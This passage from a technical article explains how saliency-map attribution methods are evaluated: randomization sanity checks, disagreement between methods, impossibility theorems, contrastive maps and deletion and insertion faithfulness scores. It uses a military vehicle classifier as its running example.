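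Still, the paired photographs rule out the strongest version of the 2018 finding, that guided backpropagation never depends on training. The result agrees with the later argument that these maps show which parts of an image get through a trained network. But it is little help with the howitzer, because the software has cropped the image to one vehicle, leaving the operator in much the same position as someone looking at an MNIST digit. A guided backpropagation map would probably highlight the vehicle whether the network was sound, faulty or random.

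### Noise gets the best score

The most damaging criticism concerns the use of the test to rank methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, began with a contradiction. They ran cascading randomization on three photo classifiers and, as expected, guided backpropagation came out worse than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Then they took a thousand photographs, replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each with blurred copies, one after another, and measured how fast the model's confidence fell. On this occlusion test, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the same three methods. (Several of the paper's authors helped to invent LRP, which also tends to do badly under randomization.)

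Part of the explanation lies in SSIM. For two patches A and B at the same place in two maps, the index contains the product

[2 m(A) m(B) + c1] / [m(A)² + m(B)² + c1] × [2 cov(A,B) + c2] / [v(A) + v(B) + c2]

where m is the mean, v the variance, cov the covariance, and c1 and c2 are small constants. If the patches are unrelated noise, their covariance is zero and the second fraction almost vanishes. With a variance of 0.04 in each patch and the usual c2 of 0.0009 for values between 0 and 1, it is 0.011. If the patches have a covariance of 0.02, it is 0.51.

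Low similarity between the maps before and after randomization counts as good in this test, so noise scores extremely well. A program that used the network's weights only to seed a random number generator would get a nearly perfect score, but its maps would be useless. Gradients in deep ReLU networks also look a lot like noise, so some of their good result may come from that noise, and a tester cannot separate this part from a real response to the weights.

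The rest of the explanation is that cascading randomization starts at the output, so the lower layers keep their trained weights until late in the process. If these layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no layer above them can, and a faithful map should leave the grass blank both before and after the upper layers are randomized. Binder and colleagues randomized the upper part of VGG-16 and found that lake surfaces, skin and grass stayed unimportant, while the outline of a fish and the features of a face stayed visible.

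Units that respond strongly also tend to stay influential, for the same reason that the bright vehicle pixel outranked the dim ground pixel under most random weights. The class score may change completely but still depend mostly on the same parts of the image.

In residual networks such as ResNet-50, skip connections carry signals around groups of layers, which further limits the effect of randomization. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer in the smaller ResNet-34, the thousand class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals. The LRP map also hardly changed, which is the right result because the network was still doing largely the same thing.

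These arguments are strongest when part of the network keeps its trained weights. They do not justify the bone X-ray maps, because every weight in that network was random. The occlusion result also leaves some doubt about guided backpropagation, because in a photograph of one object, a map that traces the object will usually pick regions that matter to the score, even if it would have traced the same object for any other class. Binder and colleagues accept that occlusion is an imperfect test, since blurring patches makes an image unlike the network's training images. They agree that changing a model's weights should change its maps if its behaviour changes too. They advise using the randomization test only as a yes-or-no check, never to rank the methods that pass it.

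### Two attempts at repair

Some of the same researchers then tried to fix the test. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two new versions, one to deal with noise and one to avoid comparing maps pixel by pixel.

Smooth MPRT (MPRT stands for model parameter randomisation test) averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing it, much as SmoothGrad does. It also randomizes the layers nearest the image first, so that random upper layers don't receive input from trained lower ones. On ImageNet classifiers, the averaging considerably worsened the results for the gradient and SmoothGrad but barely changed those for guided backpropagation. The largest difference in SSIM between methods narrowed only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 for VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 for ResNet-18.

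All the maps, including those from guided backpropagation, changed more when randomization started at the image end of the network than when it started at the output end. In both directions, randomizing a single layer was enough to reduce accuracy on ImageNet to about one in a thousand, the level of guessing. The similarity score therefore depends partly on which layers are randomized, even when the network is equally inaccurate. Full randomization is easier to interpret because both directions end with every weight random.

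Efficient MPRT uses only that end point. It sorts the values of a map into 100 bins and calculates how evenly they are spread, a quantity called entropy:

H = −[sum over bins of p × log p]

Here p is the fraction of pixels in a bin. The score is the relative increase in entropy after full randomization:

E = [H(random) − H(trained)] / H(trained)

If 90% of the trained map's pixels are in one bin and 10% in another, H is 0.33. If the random network spreads them evenly over four bins, H rises to 1.39 and E is about 3.3. The idea is that a random network's output is uninformative, so a faithful map of it should also be disordered.

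This score can mislead because a histogram ignores where the pixels are. E would be zero if a highlight moved from the vehicle to the ground without changing its range of values, but positive if the highlight stayed on the vehicle and became grainier.

Hedström and colleagues compared ten attribution methods on four combinations of network and dataset. No method was best throughout, and the rankings differed sharply from those of the original test. Guided backpropagation now ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad. The comparison also included maps of random numbers, which should rank last, but in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP scored slightly lower than the random maps.

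A reliable test should give stable scores when the image or the network is disturbed slightly, and its scores should change when the disturbance is severe. On a scale of reliability where 1 is perfect, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, depending on the setting, and the new versions between 0.53 and 0.74. The new versions are usually better, but their rankings of saliency methods are still not reliable enough to use for choosing one.

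Hedström and colleagues also found that all the methods' maps changed at least somewhat, so every method passed the yes-or-no check. This creates a problem for Binder's advice. If any change counts as a pass, the check rules out almost no methods. If the change has to be large, testers must again rely on similarity scores that favor noisy maps.

### A near-total failure in 2026

Some failures are so large that the choice of threshold hardly matters. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) splits a trained network into two networks with only non-negative weights, where the difference between their outputs equals the original output. It then applies versions of existing attribution methods to the pair, including SplitLRP, based on LRP, and SplitCAM, based on LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM.

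The check randomized the last three feed-forward layers of VGG-16, which turn the visual features found in lower layers into scores for the thousand classes. The table gives the average similarity between the maps before and after randomization, on several hundred ImageNet photographs. Deconvolution is an older method related to guided backpropagation.

| Method | HOG correlation | Rank correlation | SSIM |
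|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (absolute values) | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Gradient times input | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Deconvolution | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| SplitLRP, four versions | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45–0.56 |
| SplitCAM, six versions | 0.72–0.80 | 0.10–0.73 | 0.15–0.32 |

SplitLRP ranked the pixels in practically the same order whether the last three layers were trained or random. Binder's argument about trained lower layers would account for some resemblance, but far less than a rank correlation of 1.00. A SplitLRP map of the howitzer would probably be nearly useless for explaining why the network chose "2S1" over "tank", since the layers that compare those classes have almost no influence on the map.

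Zimmermann and Loho trace the problem to the non-negative weights, which make the signals in the split network grow so large that changes in the last layers have little effect. This fits the earlier finding that the α1β0 variant of LRP converges on one map for every class. DeepLIFT, which does not converge, has a rank correlation of only 0.27 here.

By SSIM alone, SplitLRP seems to depend on the last layers more than DeepLIFT or integrated gradients does. A change of scale may explain this, because doubling every value in a map lowers SSIM to about 0.64 but leaves the rank correlation with the original at 1. Zimmermann and Loho conclude that SplitCAM and their other gradient-based method depend on the learned weights more than all the older methods do. The SSIM scores support this conclusion, but the rank correlations do not, because gradient times input has a lower rank correlation than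 every version of SplitCAM.

SplitLRP also shows the same contradiction that Binder and colleagues found. When Zimmermann and Loho removed the highest-scoring pixels from the photographs, the class score fell faster with the best version of SplitLRP than with integrated gradients. SplitLRP can therefore locate pixels that matter to the score while showing almost nothing about how the last layers use them.

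### Interpreting a pass or a failure

A faithful map has to change when the network starts using different parts of the image, so a method whose maps cannot change is not faithful. Passing the test proves much less, because the noise generator passes too. The result also applies only to the network and type of image tested, so a method's pass on photographs does not show that it would pass on a SAR classifier or an object detector. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) ran the randomization tests separately for object detectors.

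If a map fails this test, the tester should find out why before discarding the method, starting by comparing the class scores before and after randomization. If the scores barely changed, as in ResNet-34, an unchanged map may be correct, and the tester should randomize more of the network. If the scores changed but the vehicle is still visible, redrawing the map with signed values and without the input multiplier will show whether the display or the multiplication is responsible. These may be the only problems with integrated gradients.

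If the vehicle still appears in the map after that, the tester can try images with two objects, only one of which determines the label. If the method then highlights the right object, it does depend on training, and the single-vehicle crops were too simple to show this. But if the map stays the same both when every weight is randomized and when the tester requests a map for a different class, changing how the map is displayed will not help. Guided backpropagation has failed in both ways on standard photo classifiers, which is enough reason not to show its maps to operators.

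## Why methods highlight different pixels for the same decision

Even without guided backpropagation, a developer can choose among about ten common methods. Any two of them may produce different maps of the same decision, although both work exactly as designed. A model with two inputs is enough to show this:

score = min(1, turret + 0.5 × hull)

Each input is 1 if that part of the vehicle is fully visible and 0 if it is absent. The turret is worth one point and the hull half a point, but the score cannot go above 1. The image shows both parts, so the sum is 1.5 and the score is 1.

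The gradient is zero for both the turret and the hull. The sum is half a point above the cap, so making either part slightly fainter doesn't change the output.

Occlusion gives the turret 0.5 because hiding it lowers the score from 1 to 0.5. It gives the hull 0 because the turret alone still scores 1.

To get the Shapley values, we add the parts to an empty image in both possible orders and average what each part adds. If the turret comes first, it adds 1 and the hull adds nothing. If the hull comes first, it adds 0.5 and the turret adds the remaining 0.5. The averages are 0.75 for the turret and 0.25 for the hull.

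For integrated gradients, we brighten both parts together from 0 to 1 and average the gradient along the way. The sum reaches the cap two thirds of the way. Before that point, the gradient is 1 for the turret and 0.5 for the hull. After it, both gradients are zero, so the averages are 0.67 for the turret and 0.33 for the hull.

| Method | Turret | Hull | The question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
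| Gradient | 0 | 0 | Would the score change if this part were slightly fainter? |
| Occlusion | 0.5 | 0 | How far would the score fall without this part? |
| Shapley value | 0.75 | 0.25 | How much does this part add, averaged over all orders? |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.33 | How much of the rise is due to this part as the whole vehicle brightens from black? |

These results are all correct, but each is easy to misread. If the crew hangs a net over the turret, the score will fall to 0.5, as occlusion predicts. Occlusion also gives the hull a value of zero, which a viewer could wrongly take to mean that hulls don't affect the score. A hull with no turret still scores 0.5, and that hull could belong to one of the tracked carriers that share the 2S1's running gear.

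*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces such disagreements to two causes. One is interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Here the hull adds nothing to the score once the turret is visible, because the score is capped. If the turret were fainter and contributed only 0.4, the sum would be 0.9 and the cap would not apply. Occlusion, the Shapley value and integrated gradients would then all give 0.4 for the turret and 0.5 for the hull.

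The other cause is dependence between features. Turrets and hulls nearly always appear together in training images. If a method hides the turret by painting it black, the score falls to 0.5. If it instead estimates the average score for images with a visible hull, the result is close to 1, because nearly all of those images also contain a turret. Hiding the turret then seems to barely change the score. The fill value also matters. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) points out that a feature can be relevant with one fill value and irrelevant with another.

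### How often methods disagree in practice

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often found that the methods disagreed. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare raw values from different methods, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs.

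The researchers turned these habits into six measures. Four of them compare the top k features of two explanations:

- Feature agreement is the fraction of the k features that appear in both lists.
- Rank agreement counts only those that also have the same position.
- Sign agreement counts only those with the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.

If one method ranks turret, hull and shadow as its top three features, and another ranks turret, shadow and ground, their feature agreement is 2/3 and their rank agreement is 1/3. The other two measures are rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, which is the fraction of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

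Krishna and colleagues then compared the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME and KernelSHAP on four datasets covering criminal defendants, loan applicants, news texts and photographs. By their count they used eight models, which were of six kinds, from logistic regression to the image classifier ResNet-18. On the news texts, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words.

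On the photographs, the rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001 across pixels, while the correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP was 0.90 across segments. Krishna and colleagues suggest that larger units make agreement easier, but LIME and KernelSHAP may also agree because they are similar methods, and this comparison cannot separate the two explanations. Two maps with a correlation near zero may still look alike on a screen. If the ranking used signed scores, both could show the same bright object, as happened with integrated gradients after randomization.

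In a separate online study, also with 25 participants, 14 people had met such conflicts in their own work. To settle them, seven relied on a personal rule, such as a favourite method, and two used some measure of faithfulness. The other five had no way to settle them. The paper's figure of 86% without a principled approach therefore represents 12 of those 14 people.

When the participants had to choose between two conflicting explanations, about a third of the reasons they gave were that one matched their intuition better. This is choosing by plausibility, which developers of radar systems also do. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) compares six relatives of Grad-CAM on a SAR target classifier and favours its own method, partly because that method's maps locate the target accurately and contain less background noise.

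### What the theorems prove

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight methods do the same thing with different sets of altered images. Each finds the weighted sum of features that best imitates the model on its set:

g* = the weighted sum g with the smallest average error against the model f on the altered images

SmoothGrad uses copies of the image with added noise, and the gradient method uses copies with almost none. Integrated gradients uses copies dimmed by any amount, while gradient times input uses barely dimmed ones. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion use copies with parts hidden. Depending on the method, the error is measured on the scores or on their gradients.

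Their "no free lunch" theorem starts from the best that any weighted sum could do over all possible images:

d = min over g of [max over images of the error between f and g]

No matter how well an explanation fits the model on one set of altered images, its worst error on some other set is at least d. In the turret example, the gradient amounts to a constant score of 1, which is exact for images close to today's but wrong by 1 for an empty image. The weights 1 and 0.5 are exact for every image that scores below the cap, but they give today's image a score of 1.5 instead of 1. Every weighted sum, even with a constant added, is wrong by at least 1/6 for at least one image.

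The theorem is trivial if the model is itself a weighted sum, because d is then zero. It also guarantees only that a bad set of images exists, and these may be images nobody cares about. Once the user specifies which changes matter, there is a best explanation for those changes. The theorem does not cover Grad-CAM or guided backpropagation, because they do not fit the framework.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result about a narrower group of methods, those that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input image and its output for the fill image. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, it scores each feature as if that feature's function were the whole model. Integrated gradients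 and SHAP have both properties.

Suppose a user wants to infer from such a map whether the class score rises or falls as the turret gets a little brighter. Sensitivity and specificity are the user's success rates on the two kinds of model, each taken for the worst case of its kind. For any rule based on the map,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

No way of reading the map can guarantee a better combination than tossing a coin, which gives 0.5 and 0.5, or always answering "rises", which gives 1 and 0.

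The reason is easiest to see when the turret's brightness is the only feature. Completeness then requires the turret's importance to equal the model's score at today's brightness minus its score at the fill value. Models A and B both score 0 at the fill value and 1 at today's brightness, so the turret's importance is 1 for both. But A's score rises steadily and keeps rising past today's brightness, while B's peaks at 1.2 at brightness 0.8 and is falling by today's brightness. A brighter turret would therefore raise A's score and lower B's. Models that behave identically around today's image can also give the turret different importance. Model C always scores 1, while model D's score climbs from 0 at the fill value to 1 by brightness 0.5 and then stays there. Both scores are flat around today's brightness, but the turret's importance is 0 for C and 1 for D.

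The result depends on two assumptions. First, the fill value must lie outside the range of changes that the user asks about, so the theorem does not apply to a question about blacking out the turret completely if the fill value is also black. Second, the set of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the image with straight-line behaviour elsewhere, which is true of ReLU networks of reasonable size. The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, because the gradient is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the gradient reliably detects sensitivity to sufficiently small changes, but this is little help with a change as large as a net over the turret.

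Training may not produce such awkward models, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and compared the maps with what happened when they changed single features by up to 10% of their range. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing. On three sets of small images, every method did about as well as guessing. These image tests concerned individual pixels, whereas an operator cares about whole parts of a vehicle. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiments do not show how badly the methods do on a turret-sized region.

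*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) contains a related result for the gradient. If the model could be any polynomial, knowing its score and gradient at one image doesn't limit what its scores could be at any finite number of other images. The score and gradient become informative once the user knows that the model's gradients are bounded and change smoothly.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking a concrete question and running the model repeatedly to answer it. If the score can change by at most L per unit of a feature, n random trials within a distance δ will detect a change of size ε with a sensitivity of at least

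1 − [1 − 2ε/(L × δ)]^n

and without false alarms. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs are enough for 92%. The cost rises steeply with the number of features, and for ten pixels together they estimate roughly 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90%. A tester can plan for that more easily than an operator with a minute to decide.

### When disagreement is informative

Sarpong and Commey argue that much of the reported disagreement is unsurprising because methods such as the gradient and KernelSHAP compute different quantities. In their view, a conflict reveals a problem only if both methods use the same definition of an absent feature, the same fill value, the same path and the same kinds of altered image. They advise reporting a real disagreement only after confirming that both methods explain the same output in the same units, then checking that those choices match, and then measuring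 each method's approximation error.

By this standard, the correlation of 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad is not evidence against either method. But if two runs of KernelSHAP ranked the turret and the hull differently, at least one would have to be wrong, because both runs estimate the same values.

Sarpong and Commey also cite the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues as proof that disagreement between methods is unavoidable, but the theorem does not show this. It limits what a user can learn about a model from one map, and it would still hold if every complete and linear method produced the same map.

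Their reply shows that the methods do not contradict one another, but it does not help an operator who sees only red and blue, because the colours look the same whether they represent the effect of slightly dimming a pixel or that pixel's share of the score. Someone has to decide which quantity matters for the identification, and that depends on the alternatives the operator is trying to rule out.

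### Why a T-72 and not a BMP-2?

Most maps explain one class score in isolation. Suppose the label is "T-72", a Soviet tank, and the most likely alternative is the BMP-2, a tracked infantry fighting vehicle. The tracks raise both scores by 3, while the long gun raises the T-72 score by 1 and lowers the BMP-2 score by 0.5. An ordinary T-72 map will show the tracks as three times as important as the gun, although the tracks don't help distinguish the two vehicles. Subtracting the BMP-2 map from the T-72 map leaves 0 for the tracks and 1.5 for the gun.

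This is a contrastive map. An early version, in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020), used Grad-CAM to answer questions of the form "Why P, rather than Q?". A method that Wang and Wang proposed in 2022 subtracts all the other classes at once, giving the strongest rivals the most weight:

C(i) = M(i, T-72) − sum over other classes s of w(s) × M(i, s)

w(s) = exp(z(s)) / [sum of exp(z(k)) over all classes k except T-72]

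Here M(i, s) is the ordinary map's value at pixel i for class s, and z(s) is the class score. For most gradient-based methods, computing the map from the softmax confidence instead of the class score changes only the map's overall scale.

In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the experiments on photographs of 200 kinds of bird, using images where the network's confidence in its second choice was above 0.1. The ordinary maps for the top two classes differed mostly in intensity, while the contrastive maps were almost complementary. When the researchers blurred everything except the areas that favoured the second choice, its share of the top two classes' combined confidence rose from 29% to 46% with ordinary Grad-CAM and to 76% with the contrastive version. One contrastive map also suggested that the network's first choice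 depended on a few spots in the background.

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) sorts users' questions by whether they ask about a class alone or against a rival, and about a narrow class or a broad group. "Why a sports car?", "Why a sports car and not a convertible?" and "Why a car?" each call for a different map. The researchers devised four scores for such questions and tested ten combinations of method and network type on three photo datasets. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Grad-CAM scored 42.6 on explaining a group, 22.6 on separating two similar classes and 4.5 on separating a class from the rest of its group. Other methods showed the same order.

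They conclude that groups are easier to explain than fine distinctions. If this carries over to military vehicles, maps explain "vehicle" better than "T-72 and not BMP-2", but identification requires the finer distinction. The size of the gap is uncertain because the four scores use different formulas, so their values are not directly comparable. Some of the researchers also developed Iterated Integrated Attributions, the method that came first on all four scores. When it came only third on an older contrastive score, the researchers suggested that the score was at fault.

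Contrastive maps have two further limits. They can compare the chosen class only with the network's other output classes, so a classifier without a class for decoys or farm machinery cannot produce a map of why it chose a T-72 over a tractor. They also inherit the faults of the saliency method they are built on. If that method gives nearly the same map for every class, as the α1β0 variant of LRP does, subtracting one map from another leaves almost nothing, but display software that rescales each map will show the remainder at full colour intensity.

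### One map on the screen

A display with a single heat map hides the fact that someone, usually not the operator, chose which quantity the map shows. Even closely related methods, such as LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, which both descend from Grad-CAM, can lead to opposite conclusions. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three networks on chest X-rays and measured how far the highlighted areas overlapped between two stages of training. They used 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 was the most stable, with an overlap of 0.78 against 0.70 for DenseNet201. With Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 led by 0.69 to 0.64. Elangovan and Ting want regulatory submissions to name the attribution method. A targeting display or a stored record of an attack would need to name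 at least the method, the fill value and the class the map explains.

Showing an operator several maps helps only if the maps could have disagreed. On the tables of defendants and loan applicants, Krishna and colleagues found that the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with integrated gradients. Han and colleagues' framework explains why: the two methods in each pair alter the input in the same way and differ only in the size of the alterations. An operator who sees two such maps agree therefore learns little more than they would from one map.

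Developers can also train a network so that different explanation methods agree about it. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, added a training penalty for disagreement between the gradient and integrated gradients. On housing data, the two methods' pairwise rank agreement rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which the penalty did not include, rose from 56% to 79%. The training probably makes the network behave more like a weighted sum, which would make its maps easier to interpret. But a network can be close to a weighted sum and still rely on gravel, and Schwarzschild and colleagues note that consensus alone does not make a model more interpretable.

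In SAR images, several methods may also agree because they share a source of error. Gradient times input, integrated gradients with a black baseline, and occlusion with black patches all favour bright pixels, so all three could highlight the same bright vehicle whatever the network had learned.

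## Deletion and insertion scores as measures of faithfulness

When two saliency maps disagree, a tester can test them on the classifier. If the red pixels on the howitzer produced the classifier's output of 0.97, removing them should lower that output quickly. Deletion and insertion scores are based on this idea, and researchers who propose a new attribution method usually report them as evidence that its maps are faithful. But a program has to replace each pixel it removes with some other value, and the choice of that value can decide which method scores best.

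### From pixel flipping to RISE

The earliest version of the test used black-and-white images, where removing a pixel meant flipping it to the other colour. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to colour photographs. They divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, ranked the squares by their importance in the map, and overwrote them with random colours, most important first. They stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image. Their measure is the average drop in the class score:

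AOPC = [1/(L + 1)] × sum over k from 0 to L of [f(0) − f(k)]

Here L is the number of squares overwritten and f(k) is the score after k of them. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", and higher is better. The researchers averaged it over 5,040 images from each of three datasets and compared it with the result of overwriting squares in random order. The comparison is needed because overwriting any part of an image tends to lower the score. LRP, which some of the researchers had helped to invent, came first on all three datasets. On one of them, the plain gradient did worse than random order.

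*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the deletion and insertion scores in their present form, along with the attribution method of the same name. Earlier studies had often compared saliency maps with boxes people drew around the objects, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a test that did not depend on human expectations.

To compute the deletion score, a program runs the classifier on the whole image and records its confidence in the class. It then sets the most important pixels to black, runs the classifier again, and continues in equal steps until the whole image is black. If c(k) is the confidence after step k of n, the area under the curve is

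area = (1/n) × [c(0)/2 + c(1) + … + c(n−1) + c(n)/2]

A low deletion score is good because it means that confidence fell early. For the insertion score, the program starts from an empty image (Petsiuk and colleagues used a heavily blurred copy) and restores the original pixels in the same order. The formula is the same, but a high score is good.

Suppose the crop of the howitzer consists of four patches: a sunlit turret, a sunlit hull, dark wheels and a dark shadow. Map A ranks them in that order and map B in the reverse order. The confidences below are invented.

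| Fill value | Map | Whole image | 1 patch removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 4 removed | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | A | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Black | B | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Mean colour | A | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| Mean colour | B | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.38 |

Map A scores clearly better when the fill value is black, but map B does when it is the mean colour of the image, even though the network and the maps are the same. Black greatly changes the sunlit turret and hull but hardly affects the wheels and the shadow, which are already nearly black. The mean colour is close to that of the sunlit parts, so it mostly changes the dark ones.

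The same numbers give the insertion scores for a black starting image. Restoring the patches in map A's order produces the same images as deleting them in map B's order, but in reverse. Map A therefore has an insertion score of 0.68, and map B has a score of 0.39. If both tests use the same fill value, the insertion score is the area under the curve for removing the least important pixels first.

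Scores from different papers are often not comparable, even for the same network. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that some studies use only the first 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. If we stop after deleting two of the four patches, map A's deletion score with black fill is 0.61 instead of 0.39.

Petsiuk and colleagues reported that RISE beat Grad-CAM, LIME and occlusion on both scores. On ResNet-50, RISE had a deletion score of 0.108 against 0.123 for Grad-CAM, and an insertion score of 0.727 against 0.677. RISE may have had an advantage in the deletion test because it makes its maps by darkening parts of the image to black, and the test also sets pixels to black.

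### Missing evidence or a strange image

When blacking out the turret in an image lowers the network's confidence from 0.95 to 0.60, the network may have relied on the turret, or it may be reacting to a black square in the middle of a vehicle, which did not appear in its training data. The altered image is out-of-distribution, and the network's output for such an image is a poor guide to its normal behavior. The deletion curve combines both effects, so the score cannot separate them.

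Unnatural images can also raise the classifier's confidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if the first pixels restored to a plain canvas happen to form an oval, the classifier may label the image "balloon". Partly for this reason, they started insertion from a blurred image, which leaves no sharp edges around the restored regions. They kept a constant colour for deletion because a good classifier can often infer what was in a small blurred region from its surroundings. The two standard scores therefore use different fill values, each with its own side effects.

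In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested attribution methods on a network that sorts breast MRI scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant". When they painted the patches rated most important black, the deletion scores of six methods were between 0.346 and 0.358, while removing patches in random order gave 0.355. The black patches probably disturbed the network so much that their location hardly mattered.

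The network was a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches and can leave some of them out. When Poolpol and colleagues left patches out this way, random order scored 0.512 and the two best methods 0.336. The maps had contained information about the network, but the black fill had concealed it. Leaving patches out avoids the choice of a fill value, although a transformer trained only on complete images may still process partial ones abnormally. An ordinary convolutional network can't leave patches out. The MRI network was right only 57% of the time, so the figures may differ for a more accurate one.

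### How rankings change with the fill value

The reversal in the howitzer example also happens with real networks. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They repeated the test with other fill values, including black, the mean, noise, local averages and shuffled pixels. The ranking changed so much that a researcher could favour a particular method by choosing the fill.

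Even a linear model, which just adds up weighted pixels, has no ranking that is best for every fill value. Replacing pixel i lowers its score by

w(i) × [x(i) − fill]

where w(i) is the pixel's weight. The best possible ranking puts the largest drops first. With a black fill of zero, the drop is w(i) × x(i), which is gradient times input. Picard and colleagues prove that this method, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all achieve the best possible deletion score in that case.

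Suppose the vehicle pixel from the earlier two-pixel example, with value 9 and weight 0.2, is paired with a dark shadow pixel with value 1 and weight −0.5. Because the shadow pixel's weight is negative, a darker shadow raises the howitzer score. Painting the vehicle pixel black lowers the score by 1.8, while painting the shadow pixel black raises it by 0.5. With a fill value of 5, the score drops by 0.8 for the vehicle pixel and 2.0 for the shadow pixel, so the shadow pixel should rank first. Both rankings are correct about the model, because each correctly predicts the effect of a different replacement.

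Insertion rankings were much more stable across 11 fill values, but Picard and colleagues' explanation weakens the case for preferring that score. At each step, they measured the distance between the altered image and the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from steps where the image was out-of-distribution, whereas most of the deletion score came from images close to normal ones. The stable insertion rankings may therefore mainly show which methods make an empty image recognisable again fastest.

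*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) had already preferred deletion for a similar reason: deletion starts from the real image, while insertion starts far from it. Insertion also gives higher scores to maps that spread importance over a wide area, because these restore more of the surroundings early on. That could help explain why RISE, whose maps are smooth, does so well on insertion. A map that highlights a broad area over a cropped vehicle would have the same advantage.

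When Picard and colleagues ranked 12 methods by insertion score minus deletion score, the ranking still depended on the fill. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, compared three methods on one network, ConvNeXt, and found the same order with noise, black and blur. But three methods can change places in far fewer ways than 12, and the gap between the lower two shrank from 0.13 with noise to 0.04 with blur. Methods with very different scores may stay in the same order when the fill changes, even if methods with similar scores do not.

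### Retraining and better filling

In ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", the tester computes a saliency map for every training image, replaces the most important pixels, and trains a new network of the same design on the result. Because the new network has seen filled-in regions throughout its training, they should no longer cause errors just by being unfamiliar. If the new network is much less accurate, the maps had found pixels that matter. According to Poolpol and colleagues, several attribution methods did about as well as random rankings in this test.

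However, retraining tests a new network rather than the one the map explains. Suppose the original network recognised howitzers by the turret and ignored the wheels, although the wheels would have worked equally well. A faithful map marks the turret, but with the turrets removed, the new network learns to use the wheels and is just as accurate, so the map gets a bad score. The new network can also learn from the shape of the removed areas. If the removed pixels trace the outline of a howitzer, the outline remains visible whatever colour fills it.

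ROAR also takes a lot of computation, because the tester has to train a new network for each method and each amount of removal. It scores only methods as a whole, so it produces no score for the individual map on the operator's screen.

ROAD, or "remove and debias", skips the retraining, so the test takes much less computation. It also improves the filling by replacing each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. This makes the outline of the holes harder to detect and probably keeps the images closer to normal. But a fill taken from the surroundings can leave some of the evidence in place.

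The problem is more obvious with image generators, which can fill a hole with realistic detail. Picard and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map marks the snow, but when the test removes it, the generator paints in new snow and the network's confidence stays high. Confidence also stays high when a map wrongly marks the dog, because the generator replaces the dog with more snow. The same problem would arise with a howitzer classifier that had learned to recognise gravel. The test would work only if the network used the object, which is what the tester wants to find out.

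Picard and colleagues looked for a fill that removes information without making the image strange. Existing fills that removed more information also pushed the image further from the training data. With most existing fills, the network still confidently named a class when the whole image consisted of fill. They propose computing a separate fill image for each network, one that produces values as close to zero as possible just before the last layer. This gave a better, though imperfect, compromise. Because each network gets its own fill, scores are also harder to compare between networks.

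### An average does not vouch for one map

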